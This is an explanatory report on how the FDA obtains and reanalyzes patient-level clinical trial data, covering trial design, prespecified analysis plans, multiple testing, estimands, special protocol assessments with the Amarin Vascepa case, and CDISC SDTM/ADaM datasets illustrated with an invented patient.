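# How the FDA Reanalyzes Drug Companies' Clinical Trial Data

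## Who runs drug trials and who reviews them

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, approves it. The evidence comes from clinical trials, which are experiments on people. The company designs, pays for and runs these trials, and the FDA rarely runs one. The FDA requires the company to hand over patient-level data, a separate record for each participant, and FDA staff use it to calculate the results again. This is called reanalysis, whether the staff repeat the company's method or change it.

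In 1937, a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. Senators were already working on another drug bill when it emerged that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Although the scandal concerned safety, it got the bill passed in 1962, and companies have since needed "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its label claims.

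Neither law transferred the trials to the government, mostly for practical reasons. A large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and most candidate drugs fail, so the present arrangement puts the losses on shareholders rather than taxpayers. The company also knows best how to make its drug, what dose to try, and which side effects to watch for. And it has a reason to work quickly, because its patent is running out during the trial.

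Drug companies have an obvious conflict of interest in running their own trials. The company picks the dose, the comparison, the outcome and the hospitals, and it may earn billions if the results favor its drug. Even without cheating, this can affect a trial, because trials involve many small judgment calls and people whose jobs depend on the drug will tend to find the favorable choice more reasonable. Companies also have little reason to volunteer bad news about how a trial went. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) describes an example that FDA officials gave at a workshop. Several companies had used six doctors who committed serious misconduct, and none reported them. The companies left the bad data out of their analyses but kept the sites running. No regulation required them to report the misconduct, so other companies that used the same doctors got no warning.

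### From the first volunteer to the application

The sponsor starts a trial and is responsible for it, and is usually the company that will later apply for approval. Before giving the drug to anyone, the sponsor files an Investigational New Drug application. The rules for this are in *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, testing can begin. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate. Phase 2 trials test for early signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Approval normally depends on phase 3 trials, which have several hundred to several thousand patients.

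The sponsor seldom does all this with its own employees. It often hires a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for other companies, to find hospitals, collect the data and sometimes do the statistics. Patients deal with the investigators rather than with either firm. Investigators are the doctors at each trial site who enroll patients, give the treatment and record what happens. The hospital charts, lab reports and scans from these sites are the trial's source records, and everything the FDA later receives derives from them.

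Many large trials also have a data monitoring board, a small group of outside physicians and statisticians. While the trial is running, the board reviews results by treatment group, which the sponsor's team should not see. It can recommend stopping early if the drug is doing harm, or if the benefit is already so clear that withholding the drug would be wrong. The sponsor appoints and pays the members, so the board is independent only in the sense that they should have no stake in the result and do not report interim results to the people who do.

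### What a trial measures

A phase 3 trial of a new heart drug might enroll 1,000 patients, with a computer randomly assigning 500 to the drug and 500 to a placebo, a dummy pill. This randomization is meant to ensure that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The patients on placebo are the control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. In other trials, the control group may take an existing treatment or a different dose.

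The trial is also blinded, so neither the patients nor the doctors know who takes what, and their hopes cannot affect the care or the measurements. Even if nobody reveals the assignments, patients guess which group they are in when a drug has an unmistakable side effect. The FDA considers this a serious problem when the outcome depends on effort or opinion. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of the distance a patient walks in six minutes. A trial with that flaw may not count as evidence at all.

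An endpoint is an outcome a trial is designed to measure, and the result on the primary endpoint determines whether the trial succeeded. In the heart drug example, the primary endpoint is death within two years. The FDA prefers endpoints like this one, which measure how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". It also accepts some surrogate endpoints, such as tumor shrinkage, when there is good reason to think they predict a real benefit.

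Now suppose that after two years 100 patients on placebo have died and 75 on the drug. Two numbers usually summarize such a result:

- The hazard ratio compares how fast deaths occur in the two groups among the patients still alive. Here it is about 0.73, so patients on the drug died at a rate about 27 percent lower. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.
- The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the drug did nothing and only chance were at work. Here it is about 0.04. By convention a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and the FDA commonly uses that line.

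If a reviewer found two more deaths in the drug group, perhaps among patients the investigators had lost track of, the count would be 77 against 100 and the p-value about 0.06. Those two patients in a thousand would have turned a successful trial into a failed one. They would hardly change anyone's view of the drug, since the hazard ratio would still be about 0.75. This is why it matters who counts the deaths, and why the FDA wants the individual records as well as the totals.

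### What the law requires

The statute defines "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, good enough for such experts to conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. Section 314.126 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), fills in the details. It requires a trial to separate the effect of the drug from other influences, such as "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". It then lists the features in the heart-drug example: a control group, a fair way of assigning patients, steps against bias, a well-defined measurement and a sound analysis.

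For decades the FDA's default was two such trials. The agency's June 2026 draft guidance shifts the emphasis to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might be a trial of the same drug in a closely related disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as turning the former exception into the focus. The FDA does ask more of a single trial, including very little missing data and, where there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, possibly a stricter threshold for statistical significance than the usual 0.05. Still, a sponsor with one trial has no second dataset that might expose a fluke or a flaw in the first, so the FDA's own review of the patients' records matters more.

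The FDA must find that a drug is safe for its intended use as well as effective. In practice, this means that its benefits must outweigh its risks, because every drug harms some people.

When the trials are done the sponsor files its marketing application, a New Drug Application (NDA) for most drugs or a Biologics License Application for products such as vaccines and antibodies. Section 314.50, the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, lists what goes into an NDA, and several items look like answers to the conflict of interest:

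- Tables with "the data on each patient in each study" that the company relies on to show effectiveness. The FDA can agree in advance to leave out tables that have no bearing on the review.
- The individual report form for every patient who died, or who left a trial because of a medical problem, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. This includes patients on placebo.
- A description of controlled trials that the company abandoned or never finished, so that it cannot submit only the successes.
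- The name of any contract research organization and the duties it took over, plus a statement about investigators' financial interests.

The FDA can ask for more patient records during the review, and its decision may be delayed if the company takes longer than 30 days to supply them. The same section also requires the company, on request, to send enough of the drug for government laboratories to run each of its quality tests three times.

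### The people who check

A team of FDA specialists reviews the application. The medical officer, a physician, judges whether the drug's benefit is real and worth the risk, and reads the individual cases of death and serious illness. The statistician examines the trial's design and recalculates its results from the patient-level data, which the company must send in standard formats so that FDA software can read them. Pharmacologists study the dose, how the body processes the drug, and the animal experiments. Safety staff consider which harms might appear only after millions of people take the drug. Inspectors visit some trial sites and compare the submitted data with the source records. More recently, the FDA added clinical data scientists to support the reviewers, so that reviewers can spend more time on judgment and less on searching through data.

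A senior official, the signatory authority, reads the team's assessments and makes the decision. This official can overrule the reviewers, and the written review records any remaining disagreements.

Checking whether the data are sound is a large part of this work. At the 1999 workshop, Jay Siegel, then head of an FDA review office, said that clinical and statistical reviewers often spent half or more of their time on an application assessing the validity of the data in a broad sense, according to the Institute of Medicine. This was one official's estimate, and it is now old. The work needs many staff, and the agency is now short of them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before.

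### The clock and the decision

In the late 1980s the median drug review took 29 months, according to the biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO (2026). Since 1992 companies have paid fees that help fund the reviewers, and in return the FDA has accepted deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry every five years. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* lists the current deadlines, which the agency aims to meet for 90 percent of applications (PDUFA is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act). Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

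The timetable below is for drugs whose active ingredient is new to the American market, and is counted from the day the FDA receives the application.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA accepts the application for review or refuses it as incomplete | day 60 | day 60 |
| Letter to the company on early concerns | day 74 | day 74 |
| Late-cycle meeting with the company, if there is no advisory committee | by month 9 | by month 6 |
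| Advisory committee, if there is one | by month 10 | by about month 6½ |
| Decision due | month 12 | month 8 |

The FDA also calls the company around the middle of the review to report any significant problems it has found. If the company submits a major new analysis during the review, the agency can extend its deadline by three months, but only once.

The FDA mostly meets these deadlines, which require it to make a decision but not to approve the drug. It reported that all the decisions it had made on new molecular entities in the fiscal 2025 group were on time. The next five-year agreement would keep the 10-month and 6-month goals, which start after the 60-day filing period, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. A recent voucher program for drugs that served national priorities set a much shorter target of one to two months, which Peter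 Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" in RAPS's *DIA*. McGovern (2026) wrote in November, in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, that the agency had reportedly shelved the program, though the health department maintained that it was continuing.

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts, mostly physicians and statisticians, with a patient or consumer representative. Its members hear from the company and the FDA's reviewers, usually in public, and vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA decides whether to call a meeting and does not have to follow the vote.

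At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug, sometimes on condition that the company runs further studies, or sends a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its present form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012), the letter must describe the specific deficiencies. Before 2008 the FDA sent "approvable" or "not approvable" letters, but it wanted a more neutral letter, as it explained in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008). The company can fix the problems and resubmit the application, which starts a new review period of two months for small problems or six for larger ones. It can also withdraw the application or ask for a formal hearing.

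A company can receive such a letter even if its drug does well on the primary endpoint. Summit Therapeutics, with a lung cancer drug, and Capricor Therapeutics each received one in November 2026, although both had reached a positive endpoint (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

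## Agreeing on the analysis before the results are known

In the heart-drug example, two extra deaths moved the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06. Changing the analysis can also move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold. A company that misses the threshold when it counts deaths within two years might meet it by counting deaths within eighteen months, only deaths from heart disease, or only deaths among patients who took at least 80 percent of their pills. A competent statistician could defend any of these choices, but it is a problem if someone picks one after seeing which of them worked.

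The remedy is prespecification, which means writing down the analysis before anyone knows the results. A short version goes into the protocol, the master document for running the trial, and the full version goes into the statistical analysis plan.

### Why choosing afterwards produces false positives

Suppose a drug does nothing, and the company tests it on five endpoints: death, heart attack, stroke, hospital admission and walking distance. Each test has a 0.05 chance of a false success, and so a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the endpoints are independent, so that a fluke on one makes a fluke on another no likelier, the chance that all five tests correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.774. The chance of at least one false success is the remainder:

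1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226

If a company tests a drug that has no effect on five independent endpoints, each at the 5 percent significance level, it has a 22.6 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result. The chance rises to 40 percent with ten endpoints and 64 percent with twenty.

Real endpoints overlap, since people who have heart attacks are also more likely to die. This usually lowers the chance of at least one fluke below 22.6 percent, though it stays above 5. The usual 0.05 test also counts flukes that go against the drug. If only flukes in the drug's favor matter, the chance is 2.5 percent for one test and about 12 percent for five independent tests, which is still nearly five times the intended 2.5 percent.

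The company does not even have to run all five tests. Someone can look at the data, notice that hospital admissions look promising, and test only those. The report then contains one test with a p-value of 0.03, and a reader cannot tell that it was chosen after someone saw the data. There can also be many analyses to choose from, since three endpoints, two definitions of which patients count and two ways of handling dropouts already make twelve.

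One fix is to split the 0.05 among the endpoints. With five endpoints at 0.01 each, the chance of any false success falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent, if the endpoints are independent. Even if they overlap, it can't exceed 5 percent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The shares can be unequal, say 0.04 for death and 0.01 for hospital admission. Splitting makes real benefits harder to prove, however. A trial large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at 0.05 has only about a 59 percent chance at 0.01, and the company would need about 50 percent more patients to get back to 80 percent.

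The other common solution is to test the endpoints in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure. Any success before the first endpoint that the drug doesn't affect is real. That endpoint passes by chance 5 percent of the time. Otherwise testing stops there, so the chance of any false success across the whole list is 5 percent.

The order of testing can determine which claims a company can make. If it tests deaths first and gets a p-value of 0.06, it cannot claim success on hospital admissions, even with a p-value of 0.001. Had it split the 0.05 between the two, it could have claimed success on admissions. The company has to choose its approach before the trial reports, and the FDA holds it to that choice. In its guidance for companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the FDA warned that claims without prespecified objectives and control for multiple tests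 are unlikely to get onto a drug's label.

### What the plan contains

A good plan defines the primary endpoint so precisely that two statisticians working separately would count the same patients. "Death within two years" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the two years start when the patient is assigned to a group or takes the first pill, or how to count a patient who moves abroad in month 20. The plan also names the statistical test and lists the secondary endpoints, with either the order in which they will be tested or the share of the 0.05 significance level each one gets.

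The next choice is the population, meaning which patients the analysis includes. The standard analysis includes every patient the computer assigned to a group and counts them in that group, whether or not they took the drug. Leaving out patients who stopped taking the drug can make a worthless drug look effective. Suppose 500 patients get a worthless drug, another 500 get placebo, and 100 die in each group. The drug also causes nausea, and 60 of the frailest patients stop taking it, of whom 35 die. If the company counts only the patients who kept taking their pills, it finds 65 deaths among 440 people on the drug (14.8 percent) against 100 among 500 on placebo (20 percent). The p-value is about 0.04, so the drug passes, but only because the analysis left out patients who were especially likely to die.

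Dropouts raise a related problem because their final outcomes are missing. If a patient leaves a pain trial in week four, the analyst can carry the last pain score forward, assume that the pain returned to its starting level, or estimate a score from similar patients who stayed. Carrying the score forward often makes a drug that people cannot tolerate look better than it is, because it counts pain relief they no longer get. The FDA asks sponsors to plan how they will reduce missing data and handle any that remains. Many plans include a tipping-point analysis, which tests how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion.

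The plan also has to cover interim looks, when the data monitoring board checks the results partway through. Each look gives an ineffective drug another chance to pass by luck. If the board tests at 0.05 halfway and the company tests at 0.05 again at the end, the chance of passing at least once is about 8 percent, and with five evenly spaced looks it is about 14 percent. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence early, such as a p-value below 0.005 at the halfway point and below 0.048 at the end. The two thresholds can add up to slightly more than 0.05 because both looks use the data from the first half, so a drug that passes the first by luck is more likely to pass the second too.

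Subgroup analyses invite the most abuse. A trial that fails overall will often contain some group of patients, perhaps women over 65 or people in Eastern Europe, in whom the drug seems to work. Testing ten separate subgroups gives the same 40 percent chance of at least one false positive as testing ten endpoints. So the plan lists the subgroups and specifies which of them, if any, can support a claim. The company can still report results for the others, but only as ideas to test in another trial.

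The last item is the database lock. While the trial runs, staff ask the sites about missing or implausible entries, correct the data, and decide awkward cases, such as whether to exclude a patient who turned out not to have the disease. They must do all this while blind to the treatment groups. Programmers usually write and test the analysis code with made-up treatment assignments. The company then signs the final plan, closes the database to further changes, and only afterwards links each patient to the real treatment. Anyone deciding after that whether to keep searching for two missing patients would know which answer the company preferred.

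### The estimand

Even a detailed plan can leave it unclear what the trial is estimating. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, addressed this problem in E9(R1), a guideline the FDA issued as its own guidance in 2021. Under E9(R1), a sponsor should define an estimand, a precise statement of the treatment effect it wants to measure. The definition specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome, how to summarize the difference between groups, and how to handle events during the trial that change what the outcome means.

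Take a 26-week diabetes trial that measures HbA1c, a blood test reflecting average blood sugar over the past few months. A patient on placebo starts at 8.5 percent and reaches 9.6 by week 12. The doctor cannot ethically leave it there and prescribes insulin as a rescue drug. At week 26 the patient measures 7.4, a fine result that has nothing to do with the placebo. The plan can treat this patient in several ways, three of which are common:

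| Approach | Value for this patient | What the trial then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Use the measurement despite the insulin ("treatment policy") | 7.4 | The effect of prescribing the drug, with insulin added as needed |
| Estimate the result without insulin ("hypothetical") | perhaps 9.6 | The effect of the drug if nobody received insulin |
| Count the rescue as a failure ("composite") | failure | The share of patients who control their blood sugar without rescue |

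The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose 30 of every 100 placebo patients need insulin, and they end at 7.4 on average but would have ended at 9.6 without it. The other 70 end at 8.2 on average. Nobody on the drug needs insulin, and that group averages 7.5. If the plan uses the actual measurements, the placebo average is about 8.0 and the drug's benefit is about 0.5 points. If the plan estimates what would have happened without insulin, the placebo average is about 8.6 and the benefit is about 1.1 points.

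Both figures are valid. The smaller one is closer to what a doctor can expect in practice, though it partly compares the drug with insulin. The larger one, 1.1, isolates the drug's effect but relies on a model of outcomes that nobody observed. Since a company would usually prefer to report the larger figure, it should choose its estimand before seeing either one. The trial sites also need to know the choice early, because the analysis can include week-26 measurements from patients who start insulin only if the sites keep following them.

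### Trials that change course or borrow old data

In an adaptive trial, a newer type of design, the sponsor may drop a dose or enroll more patients partway through, depending on the results so far, but it has to write the rule for the change beforehand. For example, the rule might be to stop giving the low dose if fewer than a certain number of patients on it improve. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline endorsed in June 2025, defines an adaptive design by its "prospectively planned modifications", as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*.

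The FDA already asked for such rules in its 2018 guidance, along with a justification that they control the overall false-positive rate. It was also concerned that changes to a trial could reveal how it is going. If a company suddenly enlarges its trial, doctors at the sites may guess that the results so far are middling and start treating or judging their patients differently.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a summary of what was known before the trial, and combines it with the new data. The result is a probability, such as a 98 percent chance that the drug beats placebo. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (draft, January 2026) cites Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from the phase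 2 trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. The agency's reviewers have also accepted adult data as relevant in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children.

A company could change a trial's result by changing how much weight the earlier data get. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improved in an earlier trial and 50 of 100 in the new one. The improvement rate is 50 percent using the new trial alone, 53 percent if each earlier patient counts as half a patient, and 55 percent if they count fully. Choosing the weight after seeing the results would give a company the same freedom as choosing its endpoint then. So according to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the draft, sponsors should specify and justify the prior in the protocol, including its influence on the results. They should also set the criteria for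 success and send the FDA the details before the trial starts.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, took the main message for companies to be that they may use Bayesian methods if they meet certain conditions. One condition is to work out in advance how the design would perform, often by simulating the trial many times. If the simulated drug has no effect and the trial still succeeds 15 percent of the time, the company knows before enrolling anyone that its prior has too much influence on the result.

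Bayesian methods can also make subgroup results less misleading. In one common approach, the estimate for each subgroup is a weighted average of its own result and the result for the whole trial. The estimate for a small subgroup with an extreme result therefore moves toward the overall result. The FDA's draft cites a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, in which this method helped clarify differences between regions of the world.

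### Getting the FDA's agreement in writing

A company can settle its plan before a trial starts and still find out years later that the FDA objects to it. In the 1990s, companies complained that the FDA could make new demands long after a trial had started because a new reviewer took over or the agency changed its mind. Congress responded in 1997 with special protocol assessment, a procedure in which a company and the FDA agree in writing on a trial's design before it begins.

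The company first meets the FDA, normally after phase 2, and then submits one complete protocol with specific questions. It has to explain its choice of dose, control group and endpoints, how it will limit false positives and handle missing data, and what interim analyses it plans. It cannot submit a protocol for a trial that has already begun screening patients.

The FDA aims to answer within 45 days, though it can take longer if it consults outside experts. If the company sends unsolicited changes in the meantime, the FDA normally treats the request as withdrawn, and the 45 days restart when the company submits a new version. The FDA replies with either an agreement or a "no agreement" letter that gives its reasons. After a "no agreement" letter, the company can revise the protocol or ask for a meeting. It can also run the trial unchanged, because the law does not require the FDA's agreement.

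An agreement covers the critical elements of the design, such as who can enroll, the dose, the endpoints and the main analyses. It does not cover every detail of the protocol, or whether one trial will be enough for approval. It also does not guarantee that the FDA will approve the drug, or even accept the application for review.

Once the trial has begun, the law allows the agreement to be changed only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" crucial to judging whether the drug is safe or effective has emerged since testing began. The FDA's 2018 examples include new data that cast doubt on the endpoint, a safety problem with similar drugs, and false or incomplete information from the company. Before withdrawing an agreement, the division must explain its reasons in writing and offer a meeting, and the company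 can appeal to more senior officials. If the company departs significantly from the agreed protocol, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

FDA rarely rescinds these agreements. It counted more than 1,000 in its drug center from 1997 through 2016 and put the share it had rescinded below 1 percent. Curtis Rosebraugh, the head of one of the agency's drug review offices, put the number at ten out of roughly 1,000 over the previous seven years in a sworn statement (*Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, 2015). Both figures may understate the risk for a company with a large patient trial, because the agreements also cover cancer studies in animals and tests of a drug's shelf life, and neither source counts these separately.

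### The ANCHOR trial

The best-known withdrawal involved Amarin and its drug Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil. The FDA approved Vascepa in 2012 for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people already taking statins whose triglycerides were high but not extreme, a group that NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) put at 20 percent of the US population.

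The agreement dated from July 2009, the federal judge Paul Engelmayer wrote in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015), a later lawsuit between the two sides. The trial, ANCHOR, would test whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides over 12 weeks. Triglyceride levels were a surrogate endpoint, since doctors treat these patients to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which ANCHOR would not count. Amarin therefore also had to start a much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, that would count them, and enroll at least half its patients before the FDA would look at the ANCHOR application.

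ANCHOR met every numerical target in the agreement, with Vascepa lowering triglycerides by 21.5 percent relative to placebo. Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. In October, an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 2 against approving the drug before REDUCE-IT had finished, and within two weeks the agency rescinded the agreement. Amarin appealed inside the FDA and lost at each level. In April 2015, the FDA sent a complete response letter asking for evidence that the drug prevented cardiovascular events.

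In its *Complaint*, filed in federal court the following month, Amarin argued that the link between triglycerides and heart attacks was already unproven in 2009, and that the FDA knew this and had insisted on REDUCE-IT for that reason. Starting that trial had cost Amarin more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months. Amarin argued that the FDA had then judged ANCHOR against a goal that was never in the agreed design. It also objected to the evidence behind the reversal, three large trials in which other triglyceride-lowering drugs had failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes in patients on statins. Those trials tested fenofibrate and niacin, which work differently from Vascepa, and did not focus on people with high triglycerides. In the largest, about 74 percent of patients had normal levels. One of the three, ACCORD-Lipid, was published in March 2010, two months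 before the FDA amended the ANCHOR agreement and left the endpoint in place.

Rosebraugh gave the FDA's reasoning. When the agency made the agreement, the available science suggested that improving blood fats would reduce heart disease. Then, in three trials in a row, one with more than 25,000 patients, drugs lowered triglycerides but prevented no more heart attacks or strokes than statins alone. No sound trial had shown the opposite, so the FDA could no longer treat ANCHOR's result as evidence of the benefit that patients wanted. On the day it turned Amarin down, the agency applied the same conclusion to rival drugs based on fenofibrate and niacin, withdrawing its approval for their use with statins.

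The FDA had the better scientific argument, but Amarin had a fair complaint about the timing. Two of the three trials reported results after the 2010 amendment, so the FDA had new evidence, but it had known from the start that it was accepting an unproven surrogate. It is also unclear how firmly the agreement bound the FDA. Engelmayer described these agreements as obliging the FDA to approve a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, whereas the FDA expressly denies this in its guidance. In *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, the lawyers Valentine and Varond (2016) wrote that the case had reduced confidence in the procedure and that the FDA's examples of a substantial scientific issue left the agency "nearly unlimited discretion".

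Amarin won its lawsuit at the preliminary stage, but the suit was about its right to tell doctors about ANCHOR and did not challenge the FDA's refusal. The company then finished REDUCE-IT, which did find fewer cardiovascular events. In November 2019 the same advisory committee voted 16 to 0 in favor of adding prevention of those events to the label (Brennan 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin's Vascepa Label*).

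That vote supported the drug more than it supported ANCHOR. Amarin had argued in court that the fatty acid might protect the heart in ways unrelated to triglycerides. If so, a trial that measured only triglycerides could not have shown whether Vascepa protected the heart.

### A fixed plan can still be a poor one

Amarin chose ANCHOR's endpoint in advance, got the FDA to agree to it, followed the protocol and met the endpoint. Prespecification prevents people from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but it cannot repair a trial that measures the wrong thing. A company can prespecify a 12-week trial of a drug that people will take for decades, a comparison with too low a dose of the competing drug, or a method for handling dropouts that favors its product. The p-value will be valid, but the trial will have addressed a question that few patients would ask.

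Plans are also less useful for side effects. A company can prespecify a check for liver damage if animal studies showed signs of it, but no one can list every harm that a new drug might cause. Safety reviewers therefore must search the data, and some of the patterns they find will be due to chance. They generally accept more false alarms about harm than false findings of benefit, because patients may die if a real harm is missed.

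The FDA's statisticians can also be tempted to choose an analysis for its result. They are free to depart from the company's plan, and a reviewer who tries enough alternatives will eventually find one in which a good drug fails. It therefore makes sense for them to start with the planned analysis. A different result from another method carries more weight if the reviewer had a reason for choosing that method before seeing the result. Several disputes later in this report involve companies that departed from their own plans. To detect this, a reviewer needs the dated versions of the plan and the patients' records in a form that lets someone outside the company rerun the planned analysis.

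## How patient records become datasets the FDA can analyze

Before a statistician can analyze a trial's source records, the company and its contractors have to turn them into tables. They do this in several steps, and the FDA usually receives only the results of the last few.

Suppose the heart-drug trial also has a secondary endpoint, the time from joining the trial to a first heart attack. Patient 042 at site 07 is an invented 63-year-old woman who joined on March 3, 2023. She is taking the placebo, though nobody at the site knows it.

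### From the hospital chart to the trial database

On the evening of September 13 she has chest pain, and after midnight she goes to the emergency room. A blood test finds a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the discharge letter gives a diagnosis of heart attack. The hospital's papers from this visit are the source records.

The trial needs only a fraction of this, in the same layout for every patient. The company designs a case report form, a set of electronic pages with fixed fields for details including the event, the date it began, and whether the patient was hospitalized. A coordinator at the site reads the chart and types in the answers. This already takes some judgment, because the pain began on September 13 and the diagnosis came on September 14. The form's instructions ask for the start of symptoms, so the coordinator enters September 13.

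The entries go into the trial database, which the company or its contract research organization runs. Software flags impossible entries, such as a visit dated before the patient joined the trial. If the coordinator changes an answer, the database keeps the old one and records who changed it and when. A coder then matches the coordinator's words to terms in a standard medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "MI" count as the same problem.

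In many trials, the site also sends the hospital records to a committee of outside doctors, called an adjudication committee, which decides whether each reported event meets the trial's definition. In this example, the committee agrees that patient 042 had a heart attack.

### SDTM, the data as collected

The company's programmers next copy the database into the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard layout for data as the sites collected them. The nonprofit Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) writes the standard. SDTM has separate tables for demographics, adverse events (medical problems during the trial, whatever their cause), lab results and many other topics. Every company uses the same table and column names, and a patient number links the tables.

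Patient 042 has one row in the demographics table:

| USUBJID | AGE | SEX | ARM | RFSTDTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD1-07-042 | 63 | F | Placebo | 2023-03-03 |

USUBJID combines the trial, the site and the patient. ARM is the group the computer assigned, and RFSTDTC is the date she started, in this trial the day of her first pill. Her heart attack is the third problem the site reported for her, so it is row 3 of her adverse events:

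| USUBJID | AESEQ | AETERM | AEDECOD | AESTDTC | AESER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD1-07-042 | 3 | Heart attack | Myocardial infarction | 2023-09-13 | Y |

AETERM holds the coordinator's own words and AEDECOD the dictionary term. The Y under AESER marks the event as serious. The troponin test goes in the laboratory table:

| USUBJID | LBTEST | LBORRES | LBORRESU | LBSTRESN | LBSTRESU | LBDTC |
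|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD1-07-042 | Troponin T | 0.9 | ng/mL | 900 | ng/L | 2023-09-14 |

The hospital measures troponin in nanograms per milliliter, but the trial uses nanograms per liter. The row keeps both values so a reviewer can check the conversion. With 30 lab tests at each of 15 visits, 1,000 patients would fill 450,000 rows of this table.

The consulting firm Booz Allen studied the system for the FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards*, which covers the years up to fiscal 2016. It found that most analyses in a medical review depend on four of the 44 tables that SDTM then had: demographics, whether each patient finished the trial, and two on the doses patients took. The standard also covered the usual safety analyses, but it was weaker on whether drugs work, because each disease has its own outcomes.

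### ADaM, the table behind the result

No SDTM column gives the number of days that patient 042 went without a heart attack. Programmers calculate it from the dates and store it in the Analysis Data Model (ADaM), CDISC's standard for data prepared for analysis. For this endpoint they build a time-to-event table with one row per patient. Here are three of its 1,000 rows:

| USUBJID | TRTP | STARTDT | ADT | AVAL | CNSR | EVNTDESC |
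|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD1-07-042 | Placebo | 2023-03-03 | 2023-09-13 | 195 | 0 | First heart attack |
| HD1-07-051 | Drug | 2023-03-20 | 2025-03-18 | 730 | 1 | Completed study |
| HD1-12-008 | Drug | 2023-05-02 | 2023-07-28 | 88 | 1 | Lost to follow-up |

AVAL is the number of days, counting the first as day 1. CNSR is the censoring flag, which is 0 if the event happened during follow-up and 1 if it didn't. Patient 051 finished two years without a heart attack. Patient 008 stopped answering the site's calls, so we know only that she had no heart attack in her first 88 days. The analysis includes her only through day 88.

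The statistics software works through the trial day by day. Suppose that at the start of day 195 the trial is still following 470 patients on placebo and 478 on the drug who have had no heart attack, and that one placebo patient has a heart attack that day. If the drug did nothing, the chance that the day's one heart attack would happen in the placebo group would be 470 in 948, or 0.496. The software therefore adds 1 − 0.496 = 0.504 to the placebo group's running excess of heart attacks. The p-value depends on how large the excess is at the end, compared with what chance usually produces.

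A related calculation gives the hazard ratio. If 60 placebo patients, including Patient 042, and 40 drug patients have had heart attacks by the end of the trial, the ratio is about 0.65 and the p-value about 0.04. The drug's label might then report heart attacks in 8 percent of patients on the drug and 12 percent of those on placebo.

The standard also lets programmers add columns that point from each ADaM row to its source, in this case row 3 of her adverse events. A reviewer who doubts the 195 can use them to check the event and its date. To trace the data further back, the reviewer has to ask the company or visit the site. The company doesn't have to send Patient 042's case report form, because she survived and kept taking her pills.

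### The files that explain the tables

A reviewer who opens these tables also needs to know exactly what the company meant by each column. Four kinds of supporting file help, and the FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2020), a manual for companies, has a section on each:

- The define file lists every table and column, with its meaning, its permitted values and its origin. For AVAL the origin is a formula, ADT minus STARTDT plus 1. For CNSR it is a rule, which might be to stop following patients 30 days after their last pill.
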